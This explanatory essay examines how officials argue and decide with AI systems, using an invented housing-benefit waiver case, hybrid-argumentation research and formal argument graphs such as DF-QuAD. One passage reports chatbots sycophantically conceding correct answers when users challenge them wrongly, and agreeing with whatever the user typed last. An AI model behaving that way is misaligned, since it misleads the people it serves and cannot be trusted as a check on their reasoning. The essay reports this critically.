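# Arguing and deciding with AI: hybrid argumentation, cognitive delegation, autonomy and discretion

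## Background: arguments, language models and one decision to follow

People now form many opinions and make many decisions with AI systems. A student asks a chatbot for the best objection to her essay, and a caseworker opens a file that includes a ruling recommended by an AI system. Several fields study parts of this practice. Computer scientists work on hybrid argumentation, in which people and machines exchange reasons for and against a position. Philosophers and psychologists study cognitive delegation, which means handing over a thinking task, and how it affects autonomy, a person's control over her own beliefs and actions. Lawyers and scholars of public administration study discretion, the choice a rule leaves to the official who applies it. A single decision about a modest sum of money can involve all of these.

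### An invented case

The following case is invented. A tenant works in a warehouse and receives housing benefit, a public payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. In spring his employer gave him more hours. He reported the change at the counter of the city's housing office, where a clerk wrote a note. His award letter had named the benefits office as the place to report changes, and nobody passed the note on. The city paid him £45 a week too much for 26 weeks, £1,170 in all. It now wants the money back at £15 a week, which would take a year and a half.

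The tenant asks the city to waive repayment. Under the city's rule, an official "may" do so where recovering the money would cause hardship, but the rule doesn't define hardship or set a threshold for it. The 41-page file contains award letters, payslips, the clerk's note, three months of bank statements, a doctor's letter about his daughter's asthma, and a handwritten page from the tenant explaining that he is already behind with the rent.

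The city has bought an AI system that processes each file before the official opens it. It shows her four arguments for a waiver and three against, with page references, and a recommendation to recover the full sum at £15 a week. She can accept the recommendation, reject it or change the terms. The tenant sees only a letter with the outcome, which determines how much income he has left to live on.

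The facts stay close to British practice. Under *Part 2: Classification and recovery*, the British government's guidance to councils on overpaid housing benefit (updated in 2024), a claimant makes a "claimant error" by reporting a change to the wrong department after the council has made clear which one is right. The council may then reclaim the money. The invented hardship rule is narrower than the British one, which leaves recovery of any such debt to the council's discretion.

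The AI system resembles one in Nevada, where the state's employment agency hired Google to speed up appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares a transcript of the hearing with relevant cases and the law, then recommends a decision, which a referee checks. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that officials said the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, while a person needs between ten minutes and several hours. The referee's review can add another ten to thirty minutes, so the simplest cases may take longer than before. The agency has since started using the tool, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, a hostile opinion column by a human resources consultant in The Nevada Independent. Britain's benefits department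 is testing a more modest system, which picks claims for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

### Premises, conclusions, support and attack

An argument consists of premises, the statements that someone offers as reasons, and a conclusion, the statement that those reasons are meant to establish. One of the arguments on the official's screen runs like this:

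- Premise: after rent and food the tenant has £12 a week left.
- Premise: the city would deduct £15 a week.
- Premise: a household that cannot cover rent and food is in hardship.
- Conclusion: recovery at £15 a week would cause hardship.

The premises support the conclusion, which means that anyone who accepts them has a reason to accept it. The conclusion can also be a premise in a second argument, that the city should waive the debt. The second argument needs a further premise giving a reason why the official should waive the debt, because the rule allows her to do this in cases of hardship but doesn't require it.

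An attack is an argument against another argument, and it can target a premise, the conclusion or the step between them. A bank statement from March with a balance of £900 is evidence against the first premise. A letter from the employer promising more hours from next month is evidence against the conclusion. If the £12 comes from a single month in which the tenant paid for a funeral, the figure may be accurate but a poor guide to what he can afford in an ordinary month, so the step from premises to conclusion is weak. Formal definitions tend to be stricter. In *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios*, by Ho, de Boer and colleagues, one structured argument attacks another when its conclusion is inconsistent with a statement on which the other relies.

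An attack can itself be attacked. If the £900 went on rent arrears in April, that fact defeats the objection from the March statement and so defends the original argument. *Argumentation* (2022), a paper that proposes argument as the logical foundation of AI systems for human use, describes this process as a loop. One starts with arguments for a position, looks for counterarguments, finds further arguments that answer those, and repeats until some group of arguments either upholds the position or fails to. In this scheme, a defending argument must have at least as high a priority as the argument it answers, and priority depends on context. For example, a bank record would normally have priority over the tenant's memory of his balance.

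### Beliefs and decisions

A belief is about how things are, while a decision settles what to do. The clerk's note is evidence that the tenant reported his hours, whether or not the official wants this to be true. If there isn't enough evidence, she can leave open whether he reported them. She cannot leave open what to do about the deductions in the same way, because they either run or do not run while she hesitates.

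British councils must decide separately whether an overpayment is recoverable and whether to recover it. Under *Part 2*, a council makes the first decision by asking whether an official mistake caused the overpayment, whether the claimant contributed to that mistake, and whether he could reasonably have realised that he was getting too much. If officials alone were at fault and he could not reasonably have realised, the council must write the money off. In every other case it may recover the money, but it must decide whether to do so on the merits of each case and never by blanket policy.

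In a dispute in Leicester that lasted for years, the city council and a tribunal agreed that a debt was recoverable but disagreed about whether to collect it. In 2018 the council decided to recover £1,125 from a man identified as Mr X. The tribunal agreed that he owed the money but suggested that the council not collect it, because of how the debt had arisen. The council considered this suggestion and continued to collect the debt because Mr X had given no medical or hardship grounds. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Leicester City Council (22 002 092)* (2023), the investigator found no fault because the council had properly considered its discretion.

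Simple arithmetic shows how such a disagreement can arise. Suppose the official thinks there is a probability *p* that the deductions will push the tenant into serious arrears. She counts those arrears as a loss of size *H* and the uncollected money as a loss of size *M*. On the simplest reckoning, she should waive when *p* × *H* is greater than *M*. The file helps her estimate *p*, but it does not determine how bad arrears are compared with lost money for the city. Suppose *p* is 0.6. An official who counts the arrears as twice as bad as the lost money will waive, because 0.6 × 2 is 1.2, which is more than 1. A colleague who counts them as one and a half times as bad gets 0.9 and collects, even if the two agree on everything in the file. Few officials calculate like this, and hardship is difficult to reduce to a number, but even without numbers, estimating how likely arrears are is different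 from judging how bad they would be.

### What a language model does when it produces an argument

The official's system is built around a large language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers fit these values to an enormous body of text so that, given a stretch of text, the model assigns a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results they can check, so that it follows instructions and does more than continue a document.

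To get the arguments, the software joins the rule, the 41 pages and an instruction ("list the arguments for and against a waiver, then recommend an outcome") into one long input. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If *c* is the input and the output has *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is

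P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each token thus depends on the file and on everything the model has produced so far. Many current models generate a long stretch of intermediate working before the answer, which also consists of tokens. Some can search documents or run calculations along the way.

If the model writes its recommendation first, it generates the reasons given that recommendation, and they will tend to fit it. If it writes the reasons first, the recommendation depends on them. In either case, the printed reasons need not describe what in the computation determined the outcome. The same model will also write a capable case for a waiver if the official asks for one. Its text can be fluent and still contain a correctly formatted citation with the wrong content. When the Nevada agency tried its tool on old appeals, the output sometimes referred to an incorrect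 state law and missed information in some of the documents. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed.

The Nevada contract required a success rate of 90 per cent, where success meant that state workers judged the decision correct. This measure assumes that a case has a correct decision. Appeals over eligibility usually have one, but under the hardship rule two careful officials can reach opposite outcomes without either making a mistake. In hardship cases, the test would therefore partly measure how often the output matches the grader's own choices.

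### Hybrid intelligence

The idea that such a system should work with the official instead of replacing her has had a research programme for some years. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's abilities instead of replacing them, and that reaches goals neither could reach alone. The second part of the definition is demanding, because the city would have hybrid intelligence only if the official and the system together decided better than either would alone.

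The agenda has four parts. Systems should be collaborative, which in the paper's account includes having some model of what their human partners believe and want. They should also adapt as people, tasks and circumstances change, behave within legal and moral limits, and be able to explain themselves. According to the paper, people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The official wants to know why the system recommends recovery over a waiver, and she can't learn that from the list on her screen, which has four arguments on one side and three on the other.

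The paper sets out aims and describes its example applications as preliminary. Its description of AI is also dated. In 2020 Akata and colleagues described AI systems as "idiots savants", expert in a very narrow range, and based part of their case for human partners on that limitation. One general model can now summarise the tenant's file, argue both sides and draft the letter. The case for keeping a person in the decision now has to rest more on the paper's other grounds, such as responsibility.

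Argument is one proposed way for people and AI to work together. Ho and colleagues surveyed 21 projects at the Hybrid Intelligence Centre in the Netherlands and found that 14 had to cope with conflicting information, for instance because preferences shift or data from different sources disagree. They judged formal argumentation a suitable tool for 10 of the 14. The survey, based on questionnaires and interviews, does not show whether people decide better with the tool than without it.

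### Four questions about one decision

"The official decided with the help of AI" can describe very different arrangements. We can distinguish them by asking who supplies the reasons, who does the thinking, whose values settle the matter, and who has discretion over the outcome. Small changes to the tenant's case are enough to make the answer differ from one question to the next.

Suppose the system lists its seven arguments without recommending a decision. The official checks each one against the file, strikes out two that rest on a misread payslip, spends the afternoon weighing the rest, and waives the debt. Every reason she acted on came from the system, but she worked out for herself what to conclude from them, much as she would have if the tenant's adviser had sent her the same list.

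In another version she knows the file by heart. She types in all the considerations on both sides, in her own words, and asks the system which side is stronger. It answers "recover", and she signs. She supplied the reasons, but the system weighed them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, would call this externalisation, in which another system performs the task and returns the result. They contrast it with internalisation, in which a person learns a method from the machine and can then manage without it, and with extension, in which person and tool work so closely together that the benefit vanishes without the tool. An official who had worked with the system daily for a year, leaving routine sums to it and correcting it where she knew it to be weak, might count as extended. Who does the thinking is then disputed, because the answer depends on whether a mind can include things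 outside the skull.

The values can also come from elsewhere. Suppose the official reads the file, builds the arguments, estimates the chance of serious arrears at 0.6 and enters that figure. The system multiplies it by 1.5, a weight that the finance department chose when the city bought the software, and returns "recover". The official judged the evidence, but the finance department's weight settled the outcome, and she may never have seen it. The department also has a financial interest in recovery. Under *Part 2* a British council can claim a 40 per cent subsidy from central government on a claimant-error overpayment, and it usually keeps both the subsidy and whatever it recovers. On an overpayment of £1,170 the subsidy is £468, so a waiver would leave the council £702 out of pocket and full recovery would leave it £468 ahead, before the costs of collection. The weight of 1.5 may still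 be defensible, since a council cannot spend unrecovered money on other services, but it is a judgment about what matters that the official did not make.

In the last variant, the official works without the AI system, and one word of the rule changes. She now "must" waive repayment if a household would have less than £20 a week after rent and food, and must refuse otherwise. She finds the reasons and does the sums herself. The tenant has £12, so she waives repayment. If he had £40 a week to spare, he would still have £25 after the deduction, and she would have to refuse, whatever the doctor had written about his daughter. The rule leaves her no latitude, even though no AI system is involved.

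The change from "may" to "must" also alters the tenant's position. Under "must", he can point to a sum that the official got wrong. When the decision is discretionary, he has less to point to. According to Birmingham City Council's *Appeal a benefit overpayment decision*, tenants may appeal about whether an overpayment is recoverable and how large it is, but not about how the council used its discretion to recover it. To challenge that, he would need to seek judicial review and persuade a court that the council had acted unreasonably or irrationally.

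## What hybrid argumentation is

When the official strikes two faulty arguments off the system's list, her correction stays in her own notes. The software has already produced its recommendation, and finding a misread payslip doesn't change it. Researchers in hybrid argumentation want people and software to be able to respond to each other's reasons.

### The definition and its three conditions

The Lorentz Center in Leiden hosted a workshop on hybrid argumentation from 31 March to 4 April 2025. Its announcement, *Hybrid Argumentation and Responsible AI* (2025), sets three conditions for a hybrid argumentation system: people and AI systems interact through language, give good reasons for and against the positions they suggest, and thereby improve each other's argumentation. The organisers hope that this will lead to true or acceptable opinions and to good decisions, but meeting the three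 conditions doesn't guarantee it. For example, the official could end up with a better argument for recovering the £1,170 when a waiver was still the better decision.

The language condition is the easiest to meet. It rules out a system that only shows a risk score or flags a claim for review, because the official gets no reason she could dispute and has no way to reply.

The word "good" in the next condition excludes merely statistical support for a decision. *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* (Prakken 2024) discusses an algorithm that used word combinations in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court had found a violation. It was right in 79 per cent of cases. Follow-up research found that the three strongest predictors of a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which is a legal ground.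 Prakken concludes that a statistical prediction is not a legal argument. Similarly, if tenants from one postcode usually repay in full, this might help the city to forecast its income, but the official could not give the tenant his postcode as the reason for refusing him a waiver.

The definition leaves open whether each party must argue both sides. It seems enough for the parties to cover both sides between them, since two lawyers arguing for opposing clients can improve each other's case.

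Mutual improvement is the most demanding condition. "Thereby" means the improvement must come from the exchange itself, so a better model released next year would not count. The official improves her argumentation when she drops a bad premise or answers an objection she had missed. A language model's improvement usually lasts only as long as the conversation, so the model starts from scratch on the next tenant's file unless someone stores the exchange or trains the model on it.

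Taken literally, the condition also makes success part of the concept, so an exchange that left the official's reasoning worse would not count as hybrid argumentation. It is more useful to treat improvement as an aim and then test whether a system achieves it. The University of Groningen's *Designing Hybrid Argumentation Systems* (2026), which announced a later workshop, treats improvement as an aim, describing the goal as tools that let human and machine intelligence compensate for each other's weaknesses.

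### Five cases

**A recommendation with an explanation.** Suppose the system recommends recovery and adds: "Most important factors: income, repayment history." Berman's *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory to show why such a list is not an argument. A claim needs data (specific facts in its favour) and a warrant (a general statement that connects those facts to the claim). The list doesn't say whether the tenant's income is high or low, or why income at that level favours recovery.

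Berman built a game in which a chatbot does better. The player has to guess from a stranger's music whether he is introverted. The chatbot claims that he is, and the player can ask why. It first gives her a datum (he likes high-energy music) and then, if she doesn't follow, a warrant (statistically, people who like such music are more likely to be introverted). If she knows the songs, she can decide that the generalisation doesn't fit them. The statistical model behind the chatbot is simple enough for these warrants to describe it accurately. In Berman's sample dialogue, though, the chatbot only defends its claim, and nothing the player types changes that claim. An explained recommendation like this meets the language condition if the official can question it, but it offers reasons on one side only and fails the condition of mutual improvement. Berman knew of no experiment showing that such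 arguments help people to decide.

An explanation also differs from an argument in that it accounts for how an outcome came about, while an argument gives someone a reason to accept the outcome. "The finance department set the weight at 1.5" may fully explain the system's recommendation without giving the official any reason to follow it. Conversely, in an experiment Prakken describes, GPT-3.5, an early model, received a series of questions whose correct answer was always A. It then favoured A where B was correct, and gave a substantive reason that read like an argument but did not explain the choice.

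A chatbot that agrees with everything fails the improvement condition. Suppose the official types that the tenant had £900 in March and so cannot be in hardship, and the chatbot gives three reasons why she is right. She then types that the £900 went on rent arrears, and it gives three reasons for the opposite view. The exchange takes place in language, and some of the reasons may be good, but the chatbot follows whatever she typed last, sensible or not, and so never challenges her argument. *Are conversational large language models speakers?* (Piwek, 2024) reports this behaviour in a test that challenged chatbots on the product of two large numbers. Google's Gemini conceded every time, even when the user was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT offered to recompute after each challenge. The test was informal and used 2024 models, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is today.

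**A tool that writes the whole justification.** The official asks for a justification for recovering the debt and receives two pages. The reasons may be good, but they all support recovery because that is what she asked for. She could also ask for counterarguments and replies, which would nominally satisfy the second condition. The third would still not be met, because she has made no argument for the tool to improve and has not improved the tool's. Unlike automated drafting, hybrid argumentation is an exchange and need not produce a finished text. Her use of the same software would come closer to it if she challenged the draft point by point and had it generate replies to her objections.

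In *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024) built HyEnA, a method in which people and software together find the main arguments in a large set of comments. They tested it on comments from 26,293 Dutch citizens about three proposals for relaxing COVID-19 rules in 2020, such as letting young people meet in small groups. The researchers who first analysed the consultation had one month, worked by hand, and got through less than 8 per cent of the written feedback.

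HyEnA has three phases:

- A program picks comments for each annotator that differ as much as possible from what she has already read, and selects the clearest of them. She decides whether the comment contains an argument. If the argument is new, she writes it out as a separate statement and marks it as for or against the proposal.
- Other annotators, helped by an algorithm, merge the individual lists into clusters of similar arguments.
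- Software produces one argument to represent each cluster.

The resulting arguments were more precise than those from a fully automatic method and covered a diverse set of opinions better. They also included many that experts had found by hand and some that the experts had missed, although the annotators had read fewer comments. HyEnA is therefore a good example of hybrid intelligence, but it isn't hybrid argumentation. The annotators read and write sentences without conversing with the software, and neither defends a position. The reasons for and against come from the citizens. The annotators and the software improve a shared collection of arguments, which a city could then use in an exchange about, say, its hardship policy.

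**A system could object to a draft and change its recommendation when the user replies.** Prakken describes an old dream in his field of a computer that acts as a "sparring partner" for lawyers. Suppose the official drafts a refusal on the ground that the tenant had £900 in March. The system objects that the April statement shows he spent this money on arrears, and recommends a waiver. She replies that his employer has promised him more hours from next month. The system withdraws its recommendation and proposes postponing the deductions until he receives the higher wages, and she rewrites her draft accordingly.

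This exchange meets all three conditions if the system changed its recommendation because the employer's promise is relevant to what the tenant can afford. A system that changes its recommendation after any objection would have produced the same transcript. The official could test for this by making a claim that the file plainly contradicts and seeing whether the recommendation still changes.

Language models may not judge replies well. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that models' evaluations of debates agreed with people's little more often than chance, and that the points they gave for argument quality did not reliably match their choice of winner. It also found that language models could be excellent debaters. Newer models may well evaluate better, but the result shows that a system can be persuasive without being able to tell which side argued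 well.

Persuasion succeeds when the listener changes her mind, whatever the cause. Hybrid argumentation can succeed when she keeps her opinion but gains better grounds for it, and it fails if she adopts the right opinion because the text was fluent. In a workshop abstract in IFILNOVA's *Event Programme* (2025), Anna de Liddo proposes a similar distinction for public consultation, where she thinks argumentation should explain differences and structure disagreements instead of persuading.

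### Reasonable parrots

The Leiden workshop also produced a design proposal, *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025). Musi and colleagues want chatbots that help users think critically by questioning them, whereas current ones tend to hand over a conclusion. They don't claim that models argue as people do. Their title refers to "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 for language models that predict text without understanding it.

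To illustrate their objection, Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT in April 2025 how a child could convince his parents that he needs a new smartphone. It returned a five-part strategy and offered to help write a speech. It did not ask how old the child was or why he wanted the phone, and it gave no counterarguments. They call the result a "fully-cooked" conclusion. When they asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, the chatbot did raise age, maturity and family finances. They admit that the example is anecdotal. One could also reply that ChatGPT gave the help it was asked for. That defence is weaker when an official asks for a justification, because her job is to examine whether recovery is right.

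Musi and colleagues base their proposal on three principles. Relevance requires arguments that suit the task and context. Responsibility requires the system to consistently provide evidence for its claims. Freedom requires it to manage the conversation so that discussion stays open. They then assign different dialogue moves to four "parrots", roles that a single model can play. The right-hand column below applies these roles to an official's draft, "Recover £15 a week, because the tenant reported his new hours to the wrong office."

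| Parrot | Move | Applied to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic | Challenges a starting point | What do you count as hardship? |
| Cynical | Rebuts or undermines a position or argument | The clerk's note shows that he tried to report the change. |
| Eclectic | Offers an alternative | At £5 a week he would keep £7, though repayment would take four and a half years. |
| Aristotelian | Criticises the reasoning or points out a fallacy | His mistake may make the debt recoverable, but it doesn't show that he can afford £15 a week. |

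There are several roles because language models lack consistent beliefs. Separate parrots can disagree with one another and with the user without any having to represent what "the model" thinks. Musi and colleagues tried the same prompt on three models. When the user wrote that all his friends had new phones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified an appeal to popularity, while Llama 3.1 used only two of the four parrots. These are demonstrations, and the paper does not measure whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

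The proposal also requires less than the workshop's own definition. The parrots are supposed to improve the user's reasoning "regardless of their performance", so she doesn't have to improve theirs. This makes them easier to build, but it leaves the official with the difficult job of working out for herself which objections matter. A cynical parrot will rebut a sound draft as readily as a poor one, so its objections are no more evidence that the draft is weak than the agreeable chatbot's praise was evidence that it was strong.

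### Modgil's case for reasoning jointly

Some psychological research supports the idea that an opponent helps people think. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* starts from the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in a 2011 paper and a 2017 book. They argue that reasoning evolved to help people communicate. A listener who believed everything would be easy to manipulate, so listeners benefit from examining the reasons for a claim and looking for counterarguments. Speakers then benefit from offering reasons, because careful listeners won't otherwise believe them.

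If this is what reasoning is for, we would expect people to reason badly alone. People reasoning alone tend to collect support for what they already believe, overlook reasons against it, and prefer decisions that are easy to defend. An official whose first impression is that the tenant was careless will tend to notice the pages that confirm it. In a dialogue, someone else looks for the objections she has missed. Mercier and Sperber expect dialogue to produce better results only if the participants share an interest in finding the truth or the right decision.

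Modgil infers that software could improve people's reasoning by structuring their dialogues, and that a computer could also take part, since it can search far more evidence than a person can. He suggests argument templates that come with critical questions. One template links an action in given circumstances to its effect, a goal and a value. In the tenant's case, the argument might be that because he has £12 a week left, waiving the debt will allow him to pay his rent, which keeps the family housed and protects his daughter's health. The critical questions would include whether he really has only £12 a week and whether a waiver would have undesirable side effects. Each answer can be another argument with its own critical questions. At the time, Modgil thought that software for processing ordinary language was too weak for such systems. Large language models have since removed much of that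 obstacle.

He also argues that AI systems need people to argue with. Nobody can specify human values in advance for every new situation, and it is hard for a system to learn them from what people do, because people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right. Modgil therefore wants people and AI systems to exchange arguments about hard ethical questions, much as people do when a new technology raises them. His example of such a debate is the British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose work led to a 1990 law on fertility treatment and embryo research. People would contribute their values, AI systems would contribute information and foresight, and together they might decide better than either could alone.

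Modgil's paper is a position paper, and the psychological evidence he relies on comes from people reasoning with other people. His proposal could hold even if Mercier and Sperber are wrong about evolution, as long as dialogue corrects one-sided thinking. But it depends on their condition about shared interests, which is harder to guarantee with a machine. The city chose the system, and the city's finance department gains from recovering debts. A system set up to serve that interest could argue as one-sidedly as a paid advocate. A chatbot that always agreed with the official would make her reasoning worse than if she reasoned alone, because it would find more support for her first impression than she could have found herself.

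### The objection from commitments

Modgil and the workshop's organisers treat an AI system as a party to the argument. Piwek doubts that a language model can even be a speaker. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes language as resting on a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that it is raining commits herself to not asserting that it is dry, and others may ask what entitles her to her claim. With this account, one can argue as follows:

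- Premise: a party to an argument makes assertions.
- Premise: to make an assertion is to take on a commitment, so that others can demand grounds for it and criticise whoever made it if there are none.
- Premise: a language model takes on no commitments, because it has no stake in whether its output is consistent or survives criticism.
- Conclusion: a language model cannot be a party to an argument.

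The third premise is the most contested. Piwek supports it with his arithmetic test, since a speaker who cared about her contribution would not give up a correct answer whenever someone challenged it. Even a model that stuck to correct answers would not satisfy him, because he thinks speaking involves caring how others assess what one says. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's philosophy to reach a related conclusion, that chatbots are not proper communicative agents. They adapt to what users type, but they do not reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. A forum post, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, accepts that language models can reason but denies that this settles whether anyone can hold them responsible. People used to judge responsibility by the ability to give reasons, which language models reproduce.

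The difference matters in the housing office. If the official writes that the tenant can afford £15 a week, a colleague can ask her six months later how she knew. By then the system might recommend a waiver on the same file, and criticising it for the change would be pointless. The objection doesn't make the system's reasons worthless, though, because the official can check whether the April statement shows that the £900 went on arrears, regardless of where the claim came from.

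One reply is that software can record commitments during the dialogue. In the formal dialogues that Modgil describes, participants add claims and arguments to a public commitment store and can question, concede or retract them. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) applies this to language models, using rules that Prakken developed. A model classifies every sentence as a type of move. A claim adds a statement to the speaker's commitments, a concession adds the opponent's claim, and a retraction removes a statement. Conceding the opponent's original claim, or retracting one's own, ends the dialogue. Such a record would show the official that the system had claimed that the tenant could afford £15 a week and had also accepted that he has £12 left. She could then insist that it retract one statement or explain how both can be true.

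On this reply, the commitments lie in a record outside the model, and other people have to enforce them. The record is only as good as the model that classifies the sentences and judges whether differently worded statements mean the same thing. The record can make a system's contributions consistent, but it doesn't make the system care about them or give it a reputation to lose. People use their reputations when they argue. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compared five models with human speakers in political debate and found that the models were less skilled than people at answering attacks on their character, a skill that draws on both logic and the speaker's standing.

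Another reply is that the person can carry all the commitments. Reasonable parrots fit this view, because their purpose is to improve the user's reasoning and Musi and colleagues warn against treating them as human-like arguers. The official considers the objections, adopts the reasons she finds convincing and answers for them as her own. This gives up the claim that the machine is also arguing in the strict sense, and makes it closer to a handbook of objections that adapts to her draft. The workshop's phrase "each other's argumentation" then fits poorly, because only the official has any argumentation to improve.

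It also assumes that she can defend the reasons she has adopted. Suppose she signs a refusal stating that the tenant has enough savings, a claim she took from the system without opening the bank statements. She is formally committed to it, but if he asks which savings she means, she cannot answer.

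## How a person and a machine build one argument

The official could have answered the tenant if she had seen that the refusal depended on a claim about his savings, and that this claim depended on a single bank statement. An argument graph records such dependencies in a diagram or data structure where nodes are arguments and links show which arguments support or attack others. The official and the AI system can both add to the same graph, and software can calculate which conclusions follow from it.

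### Which arguments someone can accept together

The simplest argument graphs contain only attacks. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) studies how people argue and how a computer could do the same. (Reasoning is nonmonotonic if new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.) Dung's theory uses only a set of arguments and a list of which attack which, regardless of their content, to define the sets of arguments that someone can reasonably accept together.

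Take three arguments from the tenant's file:

- **Rent:** the deductions would cost him his rent, so the city should waive the debt.
- **Savings:** he had £900 in March, so he can afford to repay.
- **Arrears:** the £900 went on rent arrears in April.

Savings attacks Rent, and Arrears attacks Savings. A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another, so Rent and Savings cannot be accepted together. Rent alone is conflict-free, but someone who accepted only Rent would have no answer to Savings. Dung therefore also requires a set to defend its members by containing an attacker of every argument that attacks one of them. A conflict-free set that does this is admissible. Rent and Arrears are admissible together, and no admissible set contains Savings.

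A cautious reasoner can find what to accept by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding every argument they defend, and repeating this until there is nothing to add. Here she starts with Arrears, adds Rent, and stops. The result is called the grounded extension.

The procedure gives no answer when two arguments attack each other and no other argument bears on them. Suppose one argument says the city should waive the debt because the family's home matters more than £1,170, and the other says it should collect because other poor households need the money. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so each forms an admissible set alone, but nobody can accept both. The grounded extension is empty because each argument has an attacker. Many hardship cases are like this, and the official still has to decide them.

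### Weights and support

Dung's graphs also treat all arguments as equally strong and have no links for support. Weighted graphs add support links and give each argument a starting weight between 0 and 1. A rule then adjusts that weight for the argument's supporters and attackers to calculate its final strength.

One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. It begins with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers, which keep their starting weights, and works its way to the main claim. If an argument has supporters with final strengths s₁ to sₘ and attackers with final strengths a₁ to aₙ, the rule combines them as follows:

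S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₘ)

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

Without supporters S is 0, and without attackers A is 0. For an argument with starting weight *v*, the final strength is

v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is at least A, and

v − v(A − S) if A is greater than S.

An argument's weight moves from its starting value toward 1 if its support outweighs the attacks on it, and toward 0 if the attacks are stronger. Two supporting arguments of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9, so extra arguments add less and less.

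Suppose, with invented weights, that the claim "waive the debt" starts at a strength of 0.5. The system proposes an argument for it with a strength of 0.8, that repayment would take the tenant's rent money, and an argument against it with a strength of 0.6, that he has savings. The claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60.

The official then attacks the savings argument, arguing that the tenant already owed this money to his landlord, and rates her attack 0.5. The savings argument drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the waiver rises to 0.75. The system replies that the tenant's employer has promised him more hours from next month. This attack on the rent argument, also rated 0.5, reduces it from 0.80 to 0.40. The waiver falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55. If the city waives repayment whenever the result is above 0.5, the tenant doesn't have to pay.

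Now suppose that the finance department had started the claim at 0.4, because it thinks the city should normally recover public money. The last column shows what happens to the same arguments:

| Stage | S | A | Waiver, starting at 0.5 | Waiver, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent against savings | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The official attacks the savings argument | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
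| The system attacks the rent argument | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The city refuses the waiver at 0.46, so the tenant now has to repay £1,170, even though nobody has added an argument or changed the strength of one. With these arguments, any starting weight below about 0.44 leads to a refusal.

With a starting weight of 0.5, the outcome depends only on whether S is greater than A. A lower weight works like a burden of proof. At 0.4, the city waives only if S exceeds A by more than about 0.17. Raising the threshold would have a similar effect. If S exceeds A by at least 0.5, as in the middle row, the tenant gets his waiver from any starting weight above zero. But in a close case, whoever sets the weights has decided the outcome, perhaps years before the tenant applied, and has taken over some of the discretion that the rule gives to the official.

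A person can also work backwards from the result she wants. If the official wanted to refuse, she could raise the starting weight of the savings argument from 0.6 to 0.8. In the final graph, where the waiver has a starting weight of 0.5, this would lower the waiver's final strength to exactly 0.5, so the city would refuse. Rago and colleagues describe such reverse engineering as a feature of DF-QuAD but warn that it is undesirable where people might manipulate the outcome.

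### Choosing the rule

The choice of rule also affects the score. Rago and colleagues designed DF-QuAD to replace an older rule, QuAD, which calculated one score from the supporting arguments alone and another from the attacking arguments alone, then averaged the two if an argument had both. In one of their examples, engineers compare ways to control the ventilation of a dining room. Letting the users control it scored 0.950 under both rules when the engineers had listed only advantages. After they added one disadvantage, that users might be negligent, the score fell to 0.675 under QuAD and to 0.850 under DF-QuAD.

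QuAD, the older rule, reacts so strongly because even a negligible attacker triggers the averaging. In the tenant's case, a waiver that starts at 0.5 and is supported only by the rent argument scores 0.90. An objection with a strength of 0.01 would reduce this to about 0.70 under QuAD, but only to 0.895 under DF-QuAD.

Rago and colleagues consider the large drop disproportionate in engineering design but say it may be appropriate elsewhere, such as in online democracy. In related work on the older rule, Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues call the search for a universally best decision-support method ill-posed. They want people to compare methods in context, with help from experts in the field, and to examine a method's assumptions as well as its results. A housing department that buys such software therefore needs to ask which rule it uses and whether experienced officials would weigh reasons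 that way.

DF-QuAD agrees with Dung's theory when a graph has no supporters and every argument starts at 1. The arguments in the grounded extension then end at 1 and all others end at 0. In the example above, Arrears and Rent stay at 1, and Savings drops to 0.

### A language model proposes and a solver calculates

People used to build these graphs by hand, which limited their use. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose dividing the work between a language model and a solver, a program that evaluates a graph by a fixed rule. In the housing office, their design would work like this:

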